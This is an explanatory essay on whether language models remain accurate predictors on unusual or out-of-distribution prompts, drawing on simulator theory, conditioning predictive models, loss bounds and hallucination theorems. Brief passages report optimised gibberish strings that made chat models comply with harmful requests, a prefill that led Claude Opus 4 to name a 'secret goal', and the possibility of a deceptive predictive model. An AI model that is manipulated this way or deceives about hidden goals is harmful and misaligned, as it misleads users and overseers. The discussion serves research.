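# Whether a language model stays an accurate model of the world under every prompt

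## The assumption that a language model stays accurate under any prompt

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Developers train it to predict very large amounts of existing writing. Good models continue an ordinary news report fluently and, for the most part, sensibly. But they may not stay accurate when the prompt resembles nothing in that writing, though a fair number of arguments about AI rely on the assumption that they do.

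Jozdien (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, describes a prompt in which a user writes that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and ends by introducing an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the strike. Although no such broadcast exists, Jozdien expects a powerful model to continue the text "with high fidelity". The continuation would reflect how society had changed between now and the impact, and the broadcast would come at a plausible time, before communications fail. On this view, the model has learned how our world behaves and can predict how it would behave with an asteroid on the way.

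The model might also write a scene from a disaster film. Most texts that open like this are presumably novels and film scripts, so the scene could be correct as a prediction of text. Or the model might write something that reads like a real broadcast but gets the emergency services, the physics and the politics wrong, and nobody has the real broadcast to compare it with.

### What training rewards, and what a prompt does

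A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is a product of probabilities for its single tokens, each one given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program that gets every factor on the right-hand side correct therefore assigns the correct probability to every text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that next-token prediction is a way of learning the left-hand side one factor at a time.

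Theorists treat the training data, a finite set of documents, as a sample from a probability distribution over texts. This training distribution, p, also covers documents that nobody wrote or collected. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the first phase of training as producing an estimate of p, which makes it a case of density estimation, an old statistical problem. An estimate equal to p would have no errors beyond those in p, but they note that reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

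Training penalizes the model at each token by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that texts with a certain opening about a wildfire continue with "contained" 80% of the time and "spreading" 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.72 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "contained" 99% and "spreading" 1% has an average loss of 1.34 bits, because its loss is very large when "spreading" comes next. The true probabilities give the lowest average loss, so log loss pushes a model towards them and away from overconfident guesses.

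Even the perfect model pays the 0.72 bits. What a model pays above that is its excess loss, and it equals a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth p to the model q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

It comes to 0.28 bits for the even split. The factor p(x) at the front weights each text by how often it occurs, so text that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model predicts for it.

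"Accurate" here means accurate at predicting text. If a prompt looks like the start of a thread on a flat-earth forum, the accurate continuation is more flat-earth claims, and a model that instead gave a correct account of the Earth's shape would be predicting badly.

This phase produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write four more questions in the style of an exam paper. The assistants that most people use come from a further phase, post-training. As *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and a character named "Assistant", and adjust the model so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. A rough assistant can be made without post-training. One early version was a base model with fourteen sample conversations placed before the user's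 request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation of the transcript.

It is unsettled whether an assistant is still a predictor after post-training, now of its own character. Marks and colleagues think this is largely right but are unsure how complete a description it is. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes a direct test on one open model. The experimenters trained the model on invented documents in which "Qwen3" believes a false claim. A pure predictor of Qwen3 should then act as if the claim were true. The model did so to a moderate degree when the claim was harmless, and much less when acting on it would hurt the user. When the experimenters instead stated Qwen3's belief in the prompt, the model did not act on the claim at all. So a result about base models may not carry over to an assistant, or vice versa.

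Fixing the start of a text and asking for the distribution of the rest is conditioning. In symbols,

p(continuation | prompt) = p(prompt followed by continuation) / p(prompt)

If the training distribution p gives a prompt zero probability, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined, so Kalai and colleagues define completions only for prompts that p could have produced. The model, however, returns a full set of probabilities for any string, and nothing in its output shows where those probabilities stop being estimates of anything.

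A rollout is a passage generated by repeatedly sampling a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the prompt. After the first token, the model is continuing text that it partly generated, so a rollout can drift from the training distribution even when the user's words were ordinary.

### Three strengths of the assumption

Someone who says that a language model is accurate may have any of these claims in mind:

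- It is accurate on typical prompts, the kind that fill its training text. The first half of a report on a flood is one.
- It is accurate on plausible prompts, meaning any opening that the world could have produced, whether or not it ever did. The asteroid broadcast belongs here, and so does a newspaper from ten years hence.
- It is accurate on all prompts, including openings that contradict themselves, openings that no author would write, and strings that someone has designed to upset the model.

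Training directly targets accuracy on typical prompts, and the claim that a model is accurate on them has the best support. But models can still make errors on prompts as ordinary as a request for someone's date of birth. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

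The claim that a language model is accurate on plausible prompts needs an argument, because training never tests the model on text that doesn't exist, such as a broadcast that nobody made. The claim is also vague, because a great many prompts could have occurred with some tiny probability, and for nearly all of them there is no record of what would have come next.

The assumption that a language model stays accurate under any prompt already looks false for the systems people use. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find strings, most of them gibberish to a human reader, that made openly available chat models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues, who in 2026 still list this result as a difficulty for their own theory, think such a string exploits a bug in the model and corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant. They doubt that the model represents the Assistant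 as a character who becomes more compliant on reading gibberish. If they are right, we can learn about the bug from the output on such a prompt, but almost nothing about the character. These chat models had been post-trained, so the evidence about base models is indirect. One could still make the assumption about an ideal future model, and some of the literature is about such models.

### The argument that prediction teaches general rules

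The best-known argument that a language model stays accurate beyond typical prompts is the simulator account. Jozdien credits it to janus, a pseudonymous writer who set it out at length in 2022, when GPT-3 was the main example.

Janus observed that almost none of the prompts people type occur word for word in the training data, yet models continue them coherently, which a lookup table could not do. The parts of language combine in far more ways than any model could memorise, so training rewards a model for learning how they combine. A model that has learned this can handle combinations that were not in its training data. Marks and colleagues make the same point with arithmetic. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication, and that procedure also works on other numbers.

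From there janus moved to an analogy with physics. Someone who watches enough objects move can infer the law of motion and apply it to starting positions that nobody has observed. In this analogy, the training texts are the observed motions, and a model reaches low loss by finding the law behind them. Training then produces a general rule for continuing text, a simulator. The people and characters whose words it generates are simulated agents (janus's word was "simulacra"), which differ from the rule as a falling apple differs from the law of gravity. A simulated agent can be stupid, malicious or desperate to win an argument even if the rule is none of these. The rule also applies to situations that never happened, which would be the reason to trust the model's output about the asteroid.

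There is some evidence that models learn this kind of structure. Zhu cites work on a model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found signs that the model had an internal representation of the board.

But janus also listed open questions about the account, and two of them bear directly on the asteroid. The first is that the opening of a text usually leaves out most of what determined how the real text continued. The second is that the training data may be a limited or lopsided sample of the possible situations, in which case many different "laws" could predict the data equally well but give different predictions outside it. Suppose one model has learned how broadcasters, governments and frightened people behave, while another has learned how news copy tends to run. The two may give nearly the same probabilities on floods and elections, but they would differ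 on the end of the world, and nobody could have told from the training loss which model they had. Janus also granted that a simulation can still run on the wrong laws, and that it will drift away from reality as it goes.

Given this large concession, the argument shows only that a model probably stays accurate some way past its training text. It doesn't establish how far or in which directions. Readers who concluded that "the model simulates whatever you describe" went further than the account did.

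Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, thought the vocabulary of simulation was partly to blame for this assumption. His example is a prompt that begins like a New York news story, in which Senator John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that an OpenAI model of the time assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model could hardly have determined which *Onion* writer was responsible, or the date. A good prediction spreads its probability over all the sources that might have produced the opening, so there is no single simulated world or author. The asteroid prompt would likewise produce a mixture of screenplays, radio dramas, hoaxes and, with very little weight, real broadcasts from a doomed planet.

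Greenblatt also objected that a model can predict very well and still generate badly, because low loss does not constrain its behaviour on sufficiently improbable text. An argument about such text therefore has to appeal to the model's architecture and training method, and he expected a rough working picture from experiments to be more useful here than reasoning from first principles. The disagreement is partly about wording. One defender of the simulator account replied that he had always taken it to mean a distribution over worlds that narrows as the prompt supplies more detail, and Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of the original.

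### The model as a predictor of the world

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, preferred the word "predictor", for much the same reasons as Greenblatt. They also say more plainly than janus did where the assumption enters. They list several things a trained language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, an agent that wants low loss, and a deceptive agent with plans of its own. Knowing that a model was trained on prediction is not enough to tell which of these it is. If this is all one knows about a model, they write, one cannot safely do anything with it, because "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

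"Conditioning Predictive Models" adds the hypothesis that a language model is a predictive model of the world. It treats the training data as the output of a camera. Some of what happens in the world ends up on the internet, somebody scrapes and filters the internet, and the camera shows the resulting text. Under this hypothesis, the model has hidden states that represent parts of the world. Given a prompt, it infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, and from those states it predicts what the camera will show next. The paper offers this as a way of thinking about the model and does not claim that anyone has found such machinery inside one.

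What a model infers from a prompt depends on what it has learned. Their example is a prompt suggesting that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. Both models are predicting as they should, but they would go on to write quite different stories. In the asteroid example, a model has far more to infer, such as who still has power, what governments have told people, and whether anyone is at work, and knowing too little about any of these can make its prediction wrong.

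Hubinger and colleagues say that training does not guarantee accuracy under every prompt, but they assume that users of future models will be able to impose "essentially arbitrary observational conditionals" unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. A user could then specify that the camera had recorded almost any text or image and get a good prediction of what follows. Specifying that the camera recorded a text is weaker than specifying that the text is true. Taken at face value, the assumption comes close to accuracy on all prompts. Hubinger and colleagues grant that such a model would be "quite a sophisticated one", and treat its distance from present models as a matter of degree. They also say that all the training data come from the past and that it is unclear whether a model can generalise from them to later dates, which bears directly on the asteroid case.

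The warning about arbitrary behaviour is consistent with the later conclusions, because it explains why the hypothesis is necessary and those conclusions all depend on the hypothesis. It is a mistake to use the conclusions without it. The warning still applies even though models have improved. Zhu writes in an October 2026 survey of the field that ordinary language pretraining "does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions" (changes that someone makes from outside) or over long chains of interaction. Several groups now train models further on records of actions and their results, which makes most sense if learning to predict ordinary text is not enough by itself.

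### Why the answer matters

Accuracy on typical prompts would be enough if people used language models only to finish news reports, but they also treat the output as evidence about a person. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. A user could then ask it what Obama would say about an event he never commented on. Jozdien hoped to have a model simulate a researcher better than any living one and to use what the simulated researcher wrote. In both cases the prompt describes something that did not happen, and the output is useful only to the extent that the model is accurate on that prompt.

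The same goes for inferences about AI systems. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, what set it apart from other assistants, and they began its private reasoning for it with a remark that it should take care not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have given it that goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover, and a text in which an AI mentions its secret goal is quite likely to be such a story or essay. The model's answer was therefore a reasonable guess about how the text would continue, but it is very poor evidence that Claude wants to make paperclips.

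## What low prediction loss guarantees, and for which prompts

A model's excess loss is an average over text from the training distribution. If the average is small, the model must be close to the truth on most of that text, but it can still be far off on a small part of it. The smaller the average is, the smaller that part must be.

### From the average to a single prompt

The chain rule also splits the divergence between the training distribution p and the model q into one term per token:

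D(p ‖ q) = Σₜ E[ D( p(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ) ]

Each term compares the true probabilities for the next token with the model's, given the text before position t. The E averages this comparison over all the preceding texts that p would produce. The identity is classical and holds for any two next-token predictors. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of tokens, includes a proof.

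Dividing both sides by the length of the text gives an average excess loss per token, ε. Let w(c) be the share of positions in the data at which the preceding text is c, and let D(c) be the divergence there. Then

ε = Σ w(c) · D(c)

A divergence is never negative, so no single term can exceed the sum:

D(c) ≤ ε / w(c)

The same step works for a group of contexts. If a group makes up a share w of the data, the average divergence over the group is at most ε / w.

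Suppose that ε is 0.01 nats, an assumption that favors the model. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Nobody can measure ε for a model of human text, because the measured loss includes the unknown loss that even a perfect model would have. Kalai and Vempala (2024) write in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that one cannot expect a model's divergence to come close to zero.

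Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence D into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event. That distance is at most √(D/2), and it can never be more than 1. With ε at 0.01 nats, the limits are:

| Share of the data | Highest possible average divergence | Highest possible average total variation |
|---|---|---|
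| 1 in 10 | 0.1 nats | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 0.71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 nats | no limit below 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 nats | no limit below 1 |

Even the first row allows sizeable errors. In the wildfire example, where the next word is "contained" 80% of the time, a model that gave it a probability of 59% would have a divergence of 0.1 nats. Once a group makes up less than 0.5% of the data, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the error.

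The last row is an extreme case, but a model can be useless at far less than 10,000 nats. Suppose the next token is certain in a group of contexts that makes up one millionth of the data, and the model gives that token a probability of one in a million. The loss at each of those positions is 13.8 nats, but this adds only about 0.000014 nats to the average over all the data. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats could fail this badly on more than 700 such groups.

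Sometimes we only need the model's most probable token to be right. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a condition for this while comparing a model with an approximation that takes less compute. If the most probable token's true probability exceeds the runner-up's by m, and the divergence is below m²/2, then the model also ranks that token first. For the wildfire report, m is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.18 nats. A model that gave both words 50% would rank neither first, and its divergence would be 0.19 nats, just above the threshold. The condition is useful when one word is clearly ahead. If the two leading words had true probabilities of 30% and 25%, the threshold would be about 0.001 nats.

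The guarantee is also hard to apply to a single prompt. Almost every passage of more than a few words is unique, so w(c) is tiny even for an ordinary prompt, and the limit for that prompt is useless. The guarantee covers only the average over a large group of prompts. A newspaper report on a flood has some support from the guarantee because it is a typical member of a large group. The asteroid broadcast belongs to a large group (news copy) but also to a tiny one (last broadcasts before the end of the world), and low average divergence over the large group is compatible with any divergence over the tiny one. The algebra gives no reason to prefer one grouping over the other, so it doesn't show that the broadcast inherits the accuracy of other news copy.

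The guarantee also depends on which prompts users choose. If they type a kind of prompt a thousand times more often than it occurs in the training distribution, errors on it have a thousand times more weight in the users' average than in the training average. The average divergence for users is at most ε times the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If users type a prompt that p would never produce, this ratio is infinite. Two models can have exactly the same loss, on any amount of data, and continue such a prompt in completely different ways.

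### Text that the model generated itself

The average in the chain rule is over beginnings drawn from p, but as the model generates text, more and more of each beginning is the model's own output. The guarantee is therefore weaker for generation than for prediction, even when the user's prompt was ordinary.

One problem is that small losses add up. An excess of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is too much for Pinsker's inequality to rule anything out for the whole text. The guarantee is stronger for short stretches. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers tests that see the real beginning of a text and must tell whether the next k tokens are real or generated. It shows that, averaged over positions, no such test can separate the two by more than √(kε/2), where ε is the excess loss per token. If ε is 0.01 nats, this bound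 is 0.22 for ten tokens, but at 200 tokens it reaches 1 and rules nothing out.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* contains two constructions that show how bad generated text can be. Greenblatt used them to argue against janus's claim that training pushes a model to produce simulations indistinguishable from the training samples.

The first example adds a token that never occurs in the data to an existing model's vocabulary. The model is changed to give this token a probability of 1% at every step and to scale down everything else to match. On real text, the model now gives each true token 99% of the probability it gave before, which raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But a rollout has a 1% chance of producing the new token at each step, so half of all rollouts contain it by the 69th token, and 99.996% contain it by the 1,000th. Since no real text contains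 the token, the true distribution gives nearly every long rollout probability zero. In Greenblatt's version, the model repeats the token forever once it appears, but someone could train the model to do anything else from that point without changing its loss on real text.

The construction works because log loss penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something that happens, but only lightly for giving some probability to something that never does. An example from Kalai and Vempala mixes any model with one that outputs only the word "yay", so that 99% of the generated documents are "yay" and 1% are what the original model would have written. The loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per document, which is less than 0.005 nats per token for a document of 1,000 tokens.

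In the second construction, the failure does not raise the model's loss. Suppose that every text in the data begins with 60 tokens, of which the last 30 are random and the first 30 are a cryptographic hash of them, meaning the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. A model that reads all 60 can compute the hash of the last 30 and check that it matches the first 30. But a model that generates text has to write the hash first and then find 30 tokens that fit it. Since it can't run the function backwards, it has to guess, and it will practically always be wrong. The check therefore succeeds on texts from the data and fails on texts the model generates. Because the loss is measured only on texts from the data, a model could predict well when the check succeeds and do anything when it fails, and still have the same loss as a model that predicts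 well in both cases.

In this example, the loss is low only in the sense that no feasible model could do better. Under the true distribution, the hash nearly determines the last thirty tokens, so a model that guesses them has a total excess loss of more than 300 nats with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The example is still fair, since nobody can train an infeasible model.

Neither construction applies to a perfect model, which would also generate exactly the true distribution. Greenblatt concedes this and adds that every model we will ever care about is imperfect. He also thought that models falling into repetitive loops showed the gap between prediction and generation in practice, but he was not confident in this explanation. Both constructions are models built by hand, so they show that a model with low loss can behave as they do, but not that training produces such a model.

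### Continuations that no efficient model can compute

As with the hash, the model cannot give the right probabilities for some other prompts because computing them would take too long, even though p produces those prompts often and a right continuation exists.

Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Many correct texts of this kind can easily be produced by multiplying two random primes and writing the product followed by the primes. A next-token predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. As far as anyone knows, no efficient method can factor the product of two large random primes, so beyond a certain size any such model will fail. The difficulty comes from the order of the text, since the product would be easy to predict if the primes came first.

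Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a general limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Autoregressive models generate text token by token. Standard ones spend only polynomial time on each token, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Lin and colleagues show that such models cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute. More training data and training time do not help. Only a model whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the text's length could avoid this limit. Approximation does not always help either, because some of these next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate, according to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), which reviews the result. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody can solve efficiently.

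A prompt fixes the beginning of a text, but a user may want to fix something else, such as how the text ends. Suppose we have an efficient model and a property of whole texts that is easy to check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that for some such pairs, no efficient autoregressive model can generate exactly the texts that have the property and that the first model could have produced. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes next-token prediction from exact conditioning over complete texts, which can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute. A user can always generate many rollouts and keep those with the property, but if only one in a billion has it, finding one takes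 about a billion rollouts. So a model could be accurate on every prompt and still give its users no practical way to impose some of the conditions they care about.

These worst-case results prove that hard distributions exist, but not that human writing is one of them to any important degree. Most of a newspaper report is presumably not hard to predict in this sense. But some text contains answers whose working the writer left out, such as the last line of a long calculation, the solution to a puzzle, or perhaps the verdict at the end of a complicated trial. A model may do better on these if it writes out intermediate steps first, which, as *Beyond Autoregression* notes, extends what a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) can compute. In a small example from 2025 described by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK" and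 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gave the correct answer, 1. They attribute the difficulty partly to models receiving tokens instead of letters. A polynomial number of extra steps still won't solve a problem that needs more than polynomial time, and the written-out steps are not how the original text would have continued.

### Why an accurate predictor makes up facts

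A model cannot learn to predict some continuations because its training data do not contain the necessary information. For this case, the hallucination theorems give a lower bound on the errors of a model that has learned its training distribution about as well as the data allow.

Kalai and Vempala study a model that generates documents without any prompt. Each training document contains at most one "factoid", a piece of information that no rule could predict, such as the fact that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The assumptions are favourable to the model:

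- the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and every factoid in them is true;
- there are many more false factoids than true ones;
- after training, every factoid that is missing from the data is equally likely to be true (a weaker version of the theorem relaxes this).

They also assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the factoids it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

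The argument starts from a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If half of all posts about somebody's lunch appear once in the data, then about half of future lunch posts will contain something that the data do not. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. Nearly all of those are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones, so about half of the lunches the model writes about will be invented. Kalai and Vempala subtract small terms from this estimate for miscalibration, the ratio of true to false factoids, and the sample size. They prove that the result is a lower bound on the rate of invention for any training algorithm, with 99% probability over training sets.

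They also describe a simple algorithm that comes close to the limit, which shows that the limit can't be much higher in general. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that occur many times in the data or follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120523. When models invent the titles of well-known articles, the cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity.

Kalai and colleagues extended this to models that answer prompts. The prompts come from a distribution μ, each prompt c has a set of valid answers V(c) and a set of errors E(c), and the training data contain no errors. The proof turns the model into a classifier. Mix valid answers with random errors, half and half, and count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the smallest number of errors that any prompt has). If the model often misclassifies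 answers in this test, it must also often generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − max |V(c)| / min |E(c)| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own answers pass the threshold with how often real answers do. Training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the loss. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. If the model has no information about a fifth of the people it is asked about, it can only guess whether a date for one of them is valid. It is wrong half the time on that fifth, so its misclassification rate is 0.1 and its error rate is at least about 0.2.

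The version for arbitrary facts replaces the misclassification rate with the share of training examples whose prompt gets an answer exactly once. It also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, so it needs a lot of data to be informative. If the share is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

A good predictor must get many of these answers wrong, and its divergence on those prompts is large. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates when only one is correct, the divergence is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. But each of these prompts is rare, and no other way of spreading the probability would do better on average, given the data. A model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in the training text, but it is then no longer calibrated and predicts that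 text less well. So the limit applies to base models, and post-training can reduce the errors.

Both theorems guarantee little about unusual prompts. The error rate in the second is an average over the prompt distribution μ, and the theorem requires that training and test prompts come from the same μ. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect more errors where it fails. They list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, but they prove nothing about them. Kalai and Vempala note that every model has some prompt on which it hallucinates most. If all prompts were that one, the hallucination rate "would be terrible", provided that the model has at least one bad prompt. If a prompt already contains all the facts, however, the model doesn't need to invent any.

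One example of a bad prompt is "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which may have no factual completion. An honest writer would break off and admit to having no idea, but people rarely publish sentences like that, so a model that predicts published text gives such a continuation a low probability. A list of fifteen made-up names may be quite a good prediction of the text.

### What training selects among the models that loss permits

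None of this shows that trained models fail on rare prompts. Someone who believes that language models stay accurate far from their training text can accept every result above and reply that these results describe which models are compatible with a low loss. Training starts with a particular architecture and uses a particular optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, so it produces some kinds of model much more readily than others. Greenblatt agrees with this much.

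A language model uses much the same weights to predict text about floods and about asteroids. To be right about floods and absurdly wrong about asteroids, it would need a mechanism that detects asteroids and switches to a worse rule. That mechanism would take up capacity without lowering the loss anywhere. A single rule for both cases is simpler, and learning it already lowers the loss on the common cases. The same argument applies to long multiplication. If training favours simple rules, the failures that the bound permits should mostly not occur, and a model should be about as accurate on a rare prompt as on common ones that need the same rule.

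A theorem partly supports the reply for one kind of failure. The new token in Greenblatt's first construction adds 0.01 nats to the loss at every step, so a model that really minimised its loss would drop it. Cao and Vempala prove a general form of this for recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Suppose that a small network can tell the model's next k tokens from real ones with an advantage α, which is the difference between how often it flags generated text and how often it flags real text. Then making the flagged continuations less likely reduces the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and a slightly larger model could build in this correction. So if a slightly larger model does not achieve a noticeably lower loss, no small network can tell the smaller model's text from real text. Their procedure is to train at one size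 and then at the next until the gain is small enough, which does not require knowing what the distinguishing network would be.

The theorem gives good reason to think that low loss guarantees more when it is reached by minimising loss. But it assumes that training finds the lowest-loss network of a given size, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to do. The model may also be very slow, since its size grows only polynomially with k but the bound on its running time grows exponentially. That leaves enough time to search through all possible continuations, which is presumably how the theorem avoids a conflict with the hash example. Most importantly for unusual prompts, the advantage is again an average over beginnings that come from real text, so a group of contexts that makes up one millionth of the data can add at most one millionth to it. The theorem therefore rules out flaws that show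 up in the continuation of ordinary text, but adds no guarantee for rare contexts.

Without experiments, the reply establishes only that a bound of 10,000 nats is not evidence that a model's predictions are bad. Evidence about their quality has to come from elsewhere. It is a mistake to conclude from the bound alone that models must fail on rare prompts, or from the low loss that they must succeed.

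The reply cannot establish that models are accurate on rare prompts, because it assumes that training favours simple rules, and that assumption is vague. Which of two rules is simpler depends on the network. A rule about how news articles usually read may well be simpler for a network than a rule about how governments behave. There is also some reason to doubt that models always learn the deeper rules. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that training first matches the model's word frequencies to those of the data, and that the model learns the finer ways words depend on context later and only partially, especially for rare material.

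A simple rule can also be the wrong one, as with the elves of San Salami, where the model errs by generalising smoothly. In ordinary text, names usually follow a phrase like "are named", so a model that extends this rule to the elves will list fifteen names. The reply correctly implies that the output will be coherent, but that doesn't help someone who wants a true statement about elves.

The reply is weaker still for prompts that somebody has searched for, because it concerns rare prompts that resemble common ones in some way that matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and a person who runs an optimiser over them is looking for the ones on which the learned rules fail. Even with a very strong tendency towards sensible rules, there could be a great many such strings.

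To find out how far the tendency extends, we have to train models on data from a known distribution and compare their predictions with the true probabilities in contexts that are rare in the training data. For prompts that the training distribution would never produce, there are no true conditional probabilities to compare the model's output with, even if a complete theory of the architecture and the optimiser let us predict that output.

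## What counts as the right continuation of an unusual prompt

A model that matches the training distribution exactly, and so has zero excess loss, can still give a user a bad answer, because it predicts how a text continues, while the user usually wants to know something about the world. This difference matters little when the model writes the second half of a report on a flood, but it matters a great deal for the asteroid broadcast, which may not even have a right continuation.

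### Conditioning on a text and conditioning on a fact

Hubinger and colleagues treat the training data as the output of a camera. They borrow an example in which a real camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the picture stays the same. Someone who can only ask what the camera will show cannot tell whether this has happened or nobody has touched the diamond. They can ask what happens next given that the camera shows a diamond, but not given that the vault contains one. A prompt can only impose conditions on what the camera shows, which are called observation conditionals.

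A language model conditions on the observation that a certain text appeared in the collected data. A prompt that begins "The bridge reopened on Monday" is evidence that somebody wrote this sentence. The bridge may have reopened, or the writer may have been mistaken, lying or writing a novel. A user who wants to condition on the fact has to find a text that makes the fact likely, which can be hard. For example, a user who wants a *New York Times* article would like to condition on the article appearing on the newspaper's website, but may only be able to type the newspaper's name, which could also appear on a parody.

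Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is probably how an article with that title would continue. When they labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this only gave them an article that claims to solve the problem. These were single samples from a fine-tuned model that is now old, but a better model would not remove the difficulty, because the prompt would still be evidence only that someone had written such a report.

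An observation is also evidence about its causes. Suppose a user wants to know how Evan Hubinger's research would go if he moved from the Bay Area to another city. A model that infers an earthquake from the move would instead predict how his research would go after a disaster. A model that knows too little about him to infer an earthquake would come closer to what the user wants.

### Prompts whose continuation nothing settles

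Hubinger and colleagues assume that there is a right prediction for the model to make. Beth Barnes doubts this in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, writing that a prompt has no well-defined correct generalisation unless that exact sequence of tokens was in the training data. Many rules fit the continuations in that data but give different continuations for other texts.

Taken literally, Barnes's claim is too strong, since it would mean that even the opening of tomorrow's weather report has no right continuation. The training distribution p avoids this problem because it also covers texts that nobody collected. But there is only one internet, so someone has to decide what would count as another sample. It could be a second collection from the same web, the web a year later, or the web as it would have been if history had gone differently. The choice makes little difference to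 the continuation of the weather report, but it matters for the asteroid broadcast, because a second collection from the same web would contain more films and hoaxes, while a different history might contain some real last broadcasts. Barnes's claim therefore seems more accurate for some prompts than for others.

Barnes suggests that if an unseen prompt has a right continuation, it is whatever would have followed the prompt if the text had been in the training data. Her example is a very expensive experiment that people are unlikely to have run. If a user describes the experiment and asks for the results, the model might predict what people would have written if they had put a made-up version into the training set, which need not be what the experiment would show. Improving the model would make it better at predicting invented results. She makes the same objection to the idea that, instead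 of hacking into a computer, someone could read its files by getting an ideal model to emulate a terminal on it.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) gives a small example of a prompt with no defined right continuation. Every text in its artificial language is a row of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it follows two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the language and its continuation is undefined. A model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's, or it could add anything else, and its loss would be the same.

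Given eight-letter prompts that broke the rules, a transformer trained on this language made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models received extra training on such prompts, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. All three reached the same loss on ordinary test data but differed widely in how often they made the numbers equal. We may prefer the model that does so most often, but the language itself gives no reason for that preference.

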